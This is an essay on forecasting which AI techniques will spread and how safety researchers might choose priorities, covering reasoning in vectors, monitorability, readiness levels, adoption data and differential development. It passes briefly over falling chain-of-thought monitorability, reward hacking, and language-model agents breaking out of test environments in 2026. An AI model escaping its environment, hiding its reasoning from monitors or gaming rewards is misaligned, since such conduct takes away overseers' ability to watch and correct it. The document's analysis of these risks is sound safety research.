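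Reasoning in vectors could also be cheaper than written reasoning. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on school mathematics, CODI got 42.2% of the answers right using about 12 tokens per problem, and a model with written reasoning got 41.6% using 31. At that ratio, a company that spends $1 billion a year on generating reasoning would save about $600 million, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds for large models. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on the same problems, at 33.1%. On some logic problems, the models gave the same answers without any reasoning vectors, so the benefit may come from how developers trained the models.

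Training is the main technical obstacle to reasoning in vectors. The internet contains an enormous amount of human reasoning in words and none in vectors. A model that feeds each vector into its next step also has to take the steps in order, so it loses the training speed that made the transformer attractive. Coconut avoids part of this problem by learning to reason in text first and then replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time. Taking steps in order is less of a disadvantage in reinforcement learning, where models already generate their attempts one token at a time, so the disadvantage shrinks as developers spend more on that stage.

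Companies have commercial reasons to keep the text. Their engineers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, their safety systems can search it for signs of misuse, and customers use it to correct their own requests. But a large enough gain in ability from dropping the text would outweigh these benefits, and a company that kept it while its rivals did not would lose customers to them.

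OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an early test of how firmly companies will defend readable reasoning. OpenAI calls preserving it a core research goal, but the company began releasing Astra in September 2026 after reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, attributes the decrease to "recurrent depth", a design that repeats layers. Redwood Research is more cautious. It calls the cause unclear and says only that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design.

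Standard transformers are also getting better at reasoning without text. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning has doubled about once a year. Keeping the standard transformer would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it.

A gradual move from readable reasoning to reasoning in vectors seems more likely than a sudden switch. Lock-in gives readable reasoning some protection, because reasoning entirely in vectors would require new training methods that have not yet worked at scale. But developers can move more of the reasoning into vectors by repeating a transformer's layers, which keeps most of the existing software, chips and skills, so lock-in does little to prevent the gradual change, which may already be under way.

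The proposals for slowing it rely on companies' cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asks developers to publish standard tests of how readable their models' reasoning is and advises them, other things being equal, not to train that reasoning to look nice. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further, proposing that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general model at least as capable as the best public one of six months earlier, including models they use only internally, and that outsiders verify the figures.

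Such reports would let each company see whether its rivals were holding back too, without forbidding anything. A company can also calculate the depth from the design before training begins, when the design is still easy to change.

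## Methods for forecasting which techniques will spread

Safety researchers who want to prepare for widely used techniques need to predict which techniques will spread. They can count papers, rate how ready a technology is, predict links between research ideas, or consult experts. They can also measure current use, follow prices and investment, or interview the people who decide whether to use a tool. Most of these methods measure something other than future use, so their records need careful reading.

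### Counting papers, keywords and patents

The simplest method is to count how many papers or patents mention a technique each year and extend the trend. The 2020 mapping study of safety research relied on such counts. Papers usually come before products, so a rising count can give years of warning, but the gap varies widely. Patents show what companies want to protect, including much that they never sell, and patent offices generally publish applications only 18 months after filing.

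Some researchers use such counts to estimate how mature a technology is. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review several attempts. One team fitted S-curves to publications, patents and grants for 31 technologies. Another sorted 136 technology trends into three bands, "watch", "prepare" and "act", with 84.9% accuracy. These estimates describe whole fields, so they cannot show which of several kinds of neural network will become the most widely used.

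Counts can also fail to signal a turning point. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni et al., 2022) ranks concepts in AI papers by how many other concepts they are linked to. "Neural network" took first place in 2005, lost it in 2011 and regained it in 2015, three years after AlexNet. The terms that displaced it, "experimental result" and "machine learning", are too general to count as rivals, but the 2011 ranking still gave no reason to expect a boom in neural networks.

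### Rating how ready a technology is

NASA devised *technology readiness levels* to describe how far a technology has come from first idea to proven product. The European Commission uses a slightly adapted version in its research funding.

| Level | Stage | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Laboratory |
| 2 | Idea for an application | Laboratory |
| 3 | Experiment showing that the idea can work | Laboratory |
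| 4 | Parts that work together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Parts that work in realistic conditions | Simulation |
| 6 | Prototype that works in realistic conditions | Simulation |
| 7 | Prototype in real use | Real world |
| 8 | Complete product, certified where necessary | Real world |
| 9 | Product with a record of real use | Real world |

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the scale to AI. They rated each technology based on the literature and products on sale, and had a panel of specialists comment on the results. They argued that a rating makes sense only for a stated level of generality. For instance, they put virtual assistants that handle set questions on one subject at level 9, assistants like Siri and Alexa at levels 7 to 9, and fully open-ended assistants, able to discuss any topic and anticipate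 what the user needs, at levels 1 to 3.

A series of ratings over time can suggest how fast a technology is maturing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated that assistants like Siri were at levels 1 to 3 in the 1990s, 3 to 7 in the 2000s and 7 to 9 in the 2010s. At that pace, open-ended assistants would have reached the market in the late 2030s. The researchers did not make that forecast, and they thought heavy investment might speed up progress. They also noted that large companies can turn a new technique into a working product in under a year, as Google did when it added the language model BERT to its search engine.

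The second edition, *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), left open-ended assistants at readiness levels 1 to 3. ChatGPT appeared later that year. The rating was not exactly wrong, because the first ChatGPT fell between two of the chart's categories. It could discuss almost anything but did not learn a user's routines or act unprompted.

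The same edition charted large language models separately. The researchers rated them highly for language tasks and described GPT-3's writing as almost indistinguishable from a person's. They therefore rated the main component of a chatbot as nearly ready and the finished assistant as distant, without connecting the two ratings.

One suggested rule is that a technology looks more promising if its readiness falls gradually, rather than steeply, as its tasks become more general. By that rule, self-driving cars looked more promising than AI assistants in 2020, but chatbots reached a billion users first.

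A technique can be ready without being popular or safe. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Clippy, an assistant released before people wanted one, put users off the idea of assistants. Vasquez and colleagues cite work by Browne and colleagues on military AI, in which commercial products at readiness level 9 could score as low as 1 on a scale that also covers governance and the readiness of data and staff.

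### Predicting links between research ideas

Krenn and colleagues tried to predict which ideas researchers would combine next. They took 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers and linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both, which produced nearly 18 million links. They had programs rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely a paper was to mention both concepts within one, three or five years. The best programs relied on features that people had chosen, such as how many links each concept already had and how many other concepts were linked to both.

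The researchers scored each program by the probability that it ranked a random pair that later became linked above a random pair that did not. Guessing scores 50%. The best programs reached 93%, and 99.5% for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

These scores are less useful than they look. Only about 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked, so most of the pairs a program flags can be false alarms. A program that caught 17 of 20 future links among 1,000 pairs but wrongly flagged 147 others could still score about 93%.

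The test also gave entrants some hindsight. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) describes an entry to the 2021 contest based on this network. Entrants received links only up to 2017, but they also received the full list of 64,719 concepts, which the organisers drew from papers up to 2020. A forecaster in 2017 would not have known which new terms were coming.

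The main limitation is that a link means only that two terms appear in the same title or abstract. It doesn't show whether the paper describes a product with a million users or an idea that nobody tries again. The programs also favour concepts that already have many links, so they mostly predict how research fashion will continue. They could help safety researchers follow that fashion sooner, but the 2020 study argued that fashion is a poor guide to which techniques get used.

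### Experts, surveys and markets

Experts can consider evidence that no program has been given and answer questions about any date, but their accuracy has been checked only for the first few years of their forecasts. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025.

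Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. But the participants did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

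Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than the formula. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helps such formulas.

Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close to the result on four of five AI tests. On the fifth, a test of hacking, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend.

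All these AI questions concerned ability. Questions about use are rarer and have less of a track record. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that people would use generative AI in 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The measured share was already 5.2% in early 2026, so the panel's first forecast was roughly right or a little low. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small play-money market on the same question, gave a 38% chance to a figure between 5% and 10%. Bets on a particular technique, such as the wager over the transformer, are rarer still.

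### Measuring actual use

A quarter of US businesses now use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). These figures give a corner shop the same weight as a bank. If one firm with 1,000 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, the 10% of firms that use AI employ 92% of the workers.

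In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), the polling company Gallup reports that 53% of employees surveyed in the third quarter of 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

The most detailed figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, three economists who survey Americans aged 18 to 64. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that 45% used generative AI in late 2024. Among people with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) found that the share of adults who used it had reached 54.6% a year later. The economists' quarterly tracker, which The FRED Blog describes, also estimates the share of work hours that involve AI and the time it saves. Poleg warns that workers estimate these savings themselves.

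AI companies can count conversations instead of relying on people's memories. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Anthropic reported the same month that users handed over a whole task in 39% of conversations with Claude, up from 27% about eight months earlier. But each company has data only on its own users and chooses what to publish.

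The logs also contain little information about who the users are. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that log-based measures tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities common to many occupations. A request to shorten a paragraph, for example, could come from a nurse or a lawyer.

Measures of use cover only the present, but a forecaster with several periods of data can project them forward with the Bass model. These measures also track products rather than techniques. A worker can report using a chatbot but seldom knows what kind of network is inside it, so researchers have to work that out separately.

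Public opinion is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because many people use technology they disapprove of. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) studied whether 40,960 people in 24 country samples thought AI was good or bad for humanity, and points out that such judgements are not the same as adoption.

### Costs and investment

A firm has a reason to adopt AI when it does a job more cheaply than a person, so falling costs can warn of wider use. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. But running the model is often a small part of the cost of a task:

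cost per task = cost of the attempt + cost of checking it + chance of failure × cost of a person doing it

Suppose a firm can pay a person $30 to do a task, or first pay $1 for an AI attempt and $6 to check it, then pay the person only if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 20% of the time, trying it first costs $31 on average (1 + 6 + 0.8 × 30), so the firm should stay with the person. Cutting the price of an attempt to ten cents would lower the average only to $30.10, while raising the success rate to 60% would lower it to $19. A forecaster who follows only the price of computing could therefore expect adoption too early, then be surprised by its speed once the success rate passes the break-even point.

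Investment in hardware shows what companies expect to sell over the next few years. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $412 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. Such spending makes AI cheaper and easier to obtain, so it can help produce the sales that companies expect. Companies can also misjudge demand, as the makers of Lisp machines did before their market collapsed in 1987.

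Forecasters can seldom tell from hardware which technique will spread, because graphics chips can run many kinds of neural network. Specialised parts such as Nvidia's "Transformer Engine" are better evidence, since the manufacturer loses money if customers stop using transformers.

### Asking people why they accept or refuse a tool

Even a cheap and capable tool may go unused if its intended users have reasons to refuse it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) report 16 interviews with practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They identified four influences on whether a person chooses to use AI: the person's background, their beliefs about the tool, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as patients or employers.

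They used these influences to explain why people in different jobs treat similar tools differently. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff often used AI to search large collections of documents. Doctors seldom used it to search patients' histories, although it could save them a lot of time. Participants mentioned doctors' confidence in their own judgement, doubts about the tools' safety, and uncertainty about liability for mistakes. One public-health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula visibly fails.

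This suggests that tools will spread sooner where users can easily spot errors and will not be sued for them. Nobody has yet scored forecasts based on this rule, and the evidence for it is limited, with only two of the interviews concerning law. The interviews also cover only people who can refuse a tool, so they don't help forecast the spread of systems that governments impose, such as Robodebt.

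### How fast AI is spreading

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve. Organisations have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and regulators slow adoption where errors are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned buildings and work around it, which took about 40 years.

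In their first survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. When they included use at home, it had spread faster than the computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that computers were expensive while chatbots are free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each one. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it in at most 3.5% of work hours.

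Newer figures show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

| What one counts in the United States | Share | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 54.6% | Bick and colleagues, 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Nearly 40% | Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 |
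| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours in which people use AI | 5.2% | St. Louis Fed economists, January–February 2026 |

AI seems to have spread very quickly when measured by how many people have tried it, but slowly when measured by hours of work. Tasks that people hand over entirely must take up less than 5.2% of work hours, because that figure includes time when a person is working alongside the AI. No survey measures these tasks across the economy, and Anthropic's figure of 39% covers only conversations with Claude.

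Two other findings support the emphasis on institutions. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked differences in AI use between the United States and Europe to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. In the survey of tasks, Bick and colleagues found that estimates of how much AI could help with each person's job explained only about half of the variation in who used it.

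Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about how work is organised, while their critics are more convincing about how many people AI already reaches. Which measure matters depends on the harm. A flattering chatbot can mislead anyone who talks to it, so the number of users matters most. Errors in unchecked work depend on how many tasks people hand over to AI. Institutions do not always slow adoption, as the sudden expansion of Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

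### A test: chatbots as they looked in late 2021

Chatbots are a hard test for these methods because ChatGPT surprised most people when it appeared in November 2022. The table shows what each method indicated, based only on information public by the end of 2021. A reconstruction is inferred now, with knowledge of what happened, so it deserves less trust than a published forecast.

| Method | What it indicated about chatbots | Status | Result |
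|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of papers | More research on language models | Reconstruction | Right, but silent on use |
| Readiness levels | Siri-like assistants on sale, open-ended ones still in research | Published in 2020 | Too slow |
| Link prediction | More papers joining language models to other ideas | Reconstruction | Right, but silent on use |
| Expert forecasts | Slow progress by language models in mathematics | Published in 2021 | Far too slow |
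| Measures of use | Demand for open-ended conversation | Reconstruction from published figures | Right |
| Costs and investment | A free chatbot would be too expensive | Reconstruction from published prices | Wrong |
| Interviews | Professionals would distrust a tool that invents facts | Reconstruction | Partly right, but missed the public |

The expert forecasts came from a project by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2021, he published professional forecasters' predictions that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of hard mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model solved 50%. The forecasters were not asked how many people would use a chatbot.

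Costs were a misleading guide because they fell so quickly. In late 2021 OpenAI charged six cents per 1,000 tokens for its largest GPT-3 model. At that price, a 5,000-token conversation would cost 30 cents, and a million of them a day would cost about $110 million a year. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, but giving the service away would still have looked reckless. In March 2023 the company began selling the model behind ChatGPT for a thirtieth of the 2021 price.

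Existing use gave the best clue about what would spread. Microsoft's developers had reported that Xiaoice, their Chinese chatbot, had talked with more than 660 million people. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A forecaster could have concluded from these figures that many people enjoy talking to a machine and that a model that wrote much better than Xiaoice was already on sale. But Xiaoice's total included people who had tried it and stopped, and most Western forecasters paid little attention to Xiaoice.

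In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In his version of 2022, companies adapt large language models to hold engaging conversations, and people pay for them because they are fun, although they are erratic and not much use for anything important. He wrote the scenario one year at a time, asking what would follow from the year before, and used no formal method beyond that. People still read it because so much of it came true, but nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that didn't, so its success doesn't show how reliable the method is.

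## Choosing safety priorities when forecasts are uncertain

There are far more AI techniques than safety teams to study them, and forecasts of which techniques will become widely used are too unreliable to be the only basis for choosing. A sensible choice also depends on how much harm each technique could do, how much of that harm research could prevent, and whether the research would still help if a different technique became widely used instead.

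### A simple priority model

Christiano gave a rough calculation of this kind in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse on average, and that thorough preparation might halve the loss. If one more researcher could do a thousandth of that preparation, they would save 1/20,000 of the future's value (0.05 × 0.001). He warned that his numbers were "very made up".

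Christiano was asking whether to work on AI risk at all. Comparing techniques requires another term, for transfer:

value of a project = chance of wide use × harm if widely used × share of harm prevented + value that transfers if another technique wins

Suppose exactly one of three hypothetical techniques will become widely used. Technique A currently seems the most likely, B is its main rival, and C is unlikely but would do a great deal of harm if adopted. One team can prevent 10% of the harm from whichever technique it studies.

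| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of wide use | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Harm if widely used | $10 billion | $15 billion | $40 billion |
| Value of a project without transfer | $600 million | $450 million | $400 million |
| Share of the benefit that transfers | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Value with transfer | $685 million | $950 million | $610 million |
| Teams already at work | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of one more team | $137 million | $475 million | $610 million |

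For B, the value without transfer is 30% × $15 billion × 10%, or $450 million. If A or C wins instead, half the benefit carries over. The expected harm from those two is $10 billion ($6 billion + $4 billion), so transfer adds $500 million (50% × 10% × $10 billion). The last row is the value divided by the number of teams, including the new one, on the assumption that each new team finds less left to do.

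A ranks first if we ignore transfer, B ranks first if we include it, and C ranks first when we count the teams already at work. The ranking also changes with the forecast. If C's chance of wide use is 2% rather than 10%, and A's is 68%, another team on C is worth only $306 million and B leads with $415 million. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance for an event like this. B ranks first or second in every version, which is a good reason to choose it without relying on any one forecast.

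The transfer shares are also guesses, and people who favour a technique will be tempted to guess high. Past cases are the best check on these guesses.

### Working on current techniques

In 2016 Christiano argued for focusing on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. Researchers could start at once, because the alignment methods then under discussion depended little on details that were still unknown. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years. In that case, developers would be more likely to build it with existing techniques.

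He added that not knowing which technique will win reduces the value of research less than one might think. If the favourite has a 60% chance, a researcher who works on it has a 60% chance of being right. Perfect foresight would raise that to 100%, making the work at most 1.67 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.6). With ten equally likely techniques, foresight would make the work ten times as valuable, so the argument holds only when there is a clear favourite. Increasing returns often produce one, because further money and talent go into improving the technique that already has the most of both.

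The main objection is that the favoured technique may fall out of use, making the safety work on it obsolete. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 blog post, calls this the "paradigmatic gap" and compares it with New York's horse problem. In the 1890s the city had more than 100,000 horses. Their manure spread typhoid, and carcasses lay in the streets. Businesses carted the waste away and turned dead horses into glue, but cars finally solved the problem, while bringing exhaust fumes and faster collisions. Horses had caused collisions too, but the remedies for a runaway horse were very different from airbags.

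Jan Leike, who led the work on grid worlds, suggested imagining very fast horses as a way to anticipate the problems of whatever would replace the horse. Someone who did this in 1890 might have thought of roads closed to pedestrians. They might also have worried needlessly about how speed affects the human body, but preparing early is worth a few false alarms.

Christiano's bet has done well so far, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained partly with rewards. He was less sure what would happen if another approach won, and said in the 2019 interview that his solution might be "totally useless" or might share subproblems with the solution people needed. He also thought that aligning expert systems would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. The history of expert systems supports only part of this, since the questions about their use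 carried over to neural networks but the programs for checking their rules did not.

### Spreading the effort

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended in 2020 that safety researchers cover a wider range of techniques and artefacts. They also asked researchers to state in each paper which issues, artefacts and techniques it covers, which it leaves out, and whether it leaves them out because the problem doesn't arise there or because the work hasn't been done yet. Users of a fake-image detector labelled "tested only on GANs" would have known about this limit before the detector failed on newer images.

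The study also suggested taking one safety issue and working out how it might arise in different kinds of system. Its example was confinement, the problem of keeping a system within set limits. Researchers had linked this problem mainly with optimisers, computer viruses and systems that search a store of knowledge, but the study pointed out that conversational systems, among others, might also learn to exceed their limits. Language models did break out of their test environments in 2026, although by then developers had turned them into agents.

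The best argument for spreading effort is that specialising in the most likely technique may be best for one researcher but not for a whole field. If 300 researchers all specialise in it, they will soon use up the easier discoveries, and the next researcher could achieve more on another technique, as with technique C in the table.

*Conceptual issues in AI safety* offers a way to check how exposed a safety project is to changes in AI. The post lists assumptions behind the AI of its time, such as that developers finish training a system before they release it. Researchers can then ask whether a safety method would work both with and without each assumption. For example, a test done before release is much less useful if the system keeps learning afterwards.

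Spreading effort can also leave every team too small. Suppose it takes 20 researchers to develop a usable safety method for any one technique. Sixty researchers could produce methods for three techniques, but if they split evenly among six, they would produce none. People who study an unpopular technique may also have no realistic system to experiment on, which makes it easier to spend years on a problem that never arises. These difficulties limit how far a field should spread its effort, but the statement of scope is still worth including because it takes only a paragraph.

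### Seeking results that hold for any technique

A safety result that applied to every technique would keep its full value whichever one became widely used. In the example, the expected harm from all three techniques is $14.5 billion. A project that applied equally to all three could match another team on C by preventing 4.2% of that total, while the team on C would have to prevent 10% of the expected harm from C.

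Some researchers hope to find such results through theory. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued in a research agenda called *Agent Foundations* that people need a theoretical understanding of why they can trust a system, even if it seems to pursue good goals. If they are right, experiments on today's systems can't provide that assurance by themselves. Christiano thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the alignment problem on paper in advance.

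The usual objection is that a theory general enough to cover every technique may be too abstract to improve any real system. If the project in the example prevented only 1% of the harm, it would be worth $145 million, barely more than adding a fifth team to work on the favourite technique. Researchers seem to share this concern, since work on agent foundations has not grown the way other safety research has. But their choices may also reflect what conferences accept and companies fund.

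Behavioural tests, such as Miner's questions for voice assistants, are a more modest kind of general result, because people can run them without knowing how the system works. But they only find faults, and fixing a fault usually takes knowledge of the technique. The early work on agents produced better tests than fixes.

### Influencing which technique spreads

Safety researchers can also try to change which techniques become widely used. Governments and companies influence this through what they buy, the standards they agree on, and the law. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects government and business customers to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often know much less than the seller. A large buyer can therefore create demand for a safer product if it chooses by the right criterion, which hospitals failed to do when they chose software by how well it predicted cost.

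Differential technology development, a broader version of this strategy, means trying to delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues' *Differential technology development* (2022) distinguishes safety technologies, defensive technologies and low-risk substitutes. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives carbon capture as an example of a safety technology, because it reduces the harm from an existing power station. Vaccines are defensive, and clean energy can substitute for coal. In AI, the equivalents might be a better sandbox for agents, a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do, and a model whose reasoning people can read. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the same idea to AI capabilities, proposing that international projects speed up helpful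 ones relative to risky ones.

The strongest argument for this approach is that the order of inventions can matter even if people eventually make all of them. Sandberg points out that nothing required long sea voyages to begin before vaccines existed. If vaccines had come first, Europeans might not have carried devastating epidemics to the Americas.

Slowing a technology is harder. Sandberg surveyed past bans and concluded that they can work when the technology needs large, visible and expensive equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. An international ban on blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. The US government largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the code and had good reasons to want it.

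AI has features of both cases. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which governments can find, but a model with open weights is as easy to copy as encryption software. Legal limits are therefore more likely to work before release than after. But demand is strong at every stage, and no single authority governs all developers.

The main objection is that people often cannot tell which technologies reduce risk. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make a country more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote because it might help control dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now say superintelligence reduces risk. Training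 on human feedback is just as hard to classify, as the dispute between Christiano and Habryka showed.

This objection is strongest against plans to favour an entire technique for decades, and weaker against specific measures whose effects people can check within months, such as a rule that agents must run in a working sandbox.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone who wants to influence adoption also has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. The growing subsidy in Arthur's model is one example of this problem.

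Waiting for better evidence can be a mistake when a safeguard would cost much more to add later. Suppose it costs $1 million to add to a shared standard before release and $20 million once thousands of firms have built products on that standard. Adding it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 5%, even before counting any harm done in the meantime. Developers faced this kind of late expense when they had to add permission checks to existing Model Context Protocol servers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that the case for intervening against risks that spread through connected systems can weaken over time, because a better-informed measure may come too late to work.

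*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to Collingridge's dilemma: regulators can keep their rules flexible, or researchers can try to predict possible futures early. Collingridge put more trust in flexibility. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain that he advised people to keep several options open and prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The largest AI training runs have most of these features. Genus and Stirling also point out that, although he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, he did not explain how to identify them or give them any power.

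The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. Edward Parson, an environmental law scholar, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, people can predict that a new engine's exhaust will contain pollutants without fully understanding the engine. Reward hacking and Robodebt's averaging errors were similarly predictable. Parson considers harms harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, and he includes AI among the technologies too loosely defined for rules to target easily.

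General tests and theory can be ready before anyone knows which technique will become widely used, which reduces the need for foresight. Spreading research across techniques makes switching easier, because a rival technique is a more realistic alternative if some safety work on it has already been done. Work on current techniques does less to ease the dilemma, since it usually produces results after many people already depend on the system.

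Influencing adoption helps most when it keeps decisions reversible. A small trial, like Amsterdam's welfare pilot, shows some of a system's effects while the system is still easy to abandon. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that defences and substitutes can still be useful even after a harmful technology has spread.

### Rare systems that could cause a catastrophe

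Some safety researchers would object to using how widely a technique will be used as the starting point for setting priorities. The worst AI disaster might come from a single system that the public never uses, such as a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research. A ranking by expected number of users would put that model near the bottom.

This objection reflects a disagreement about the purpose of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises the tendency to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, and considers a simpler definition that covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI. Under the broader definition, researchers should compare a welfare score and an internal model with each other, so they need a measure that applies to both.

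Expected harm can also account for dangerous systems with few users if we replace "chance of wide use" with "chance that anyone builds and uses it". Suppose an internal model with only one user has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is $10 billion, more than the $6 billion from technique A. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm drops to $100 million, and we can't tell from existing evidence which estimate is closer. For dangers like this, it makes more sense to reserve some research effort in advance than to allocate all of it based on the latest guess.

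Ordinary harms still deserve a large share of safety effort. Parson compares the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which may eventually kill about 4,000 people through cancer, with coal-fired power stations, which killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. The comparison is imperfect, since nuclear power's record is good partly because people took the danger seriously, and an AI catastrophe might have no comparable upper limit.

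Parson also explains why rare, severe risks are sometimes easier to control than common ones. Skilled organisations run the small number of nuclear plants, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules for them, so engineers can build in several layers of protection without predicting every accident. Similarly, only a few companies have the most powerful internal AI models, but those companies compete, and they disagree with their critics about how strict the rules should be. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for at least "building the brakes", so that developers could slow down if the evidence of danger grew stronger, and regards feasibility as one of the hard questions.

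Internal models can also affect people who never use them. A fault in a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for coding, could reach products used by millions. Companies also tend to build their internal and public models with the same techniques, so research on a widely used technique can protect against harm from both. But no outside buyer can demand that a company apply this research to its internal models. CNAS treats internal use as a market of its own, and the developer is also the customer in that market.
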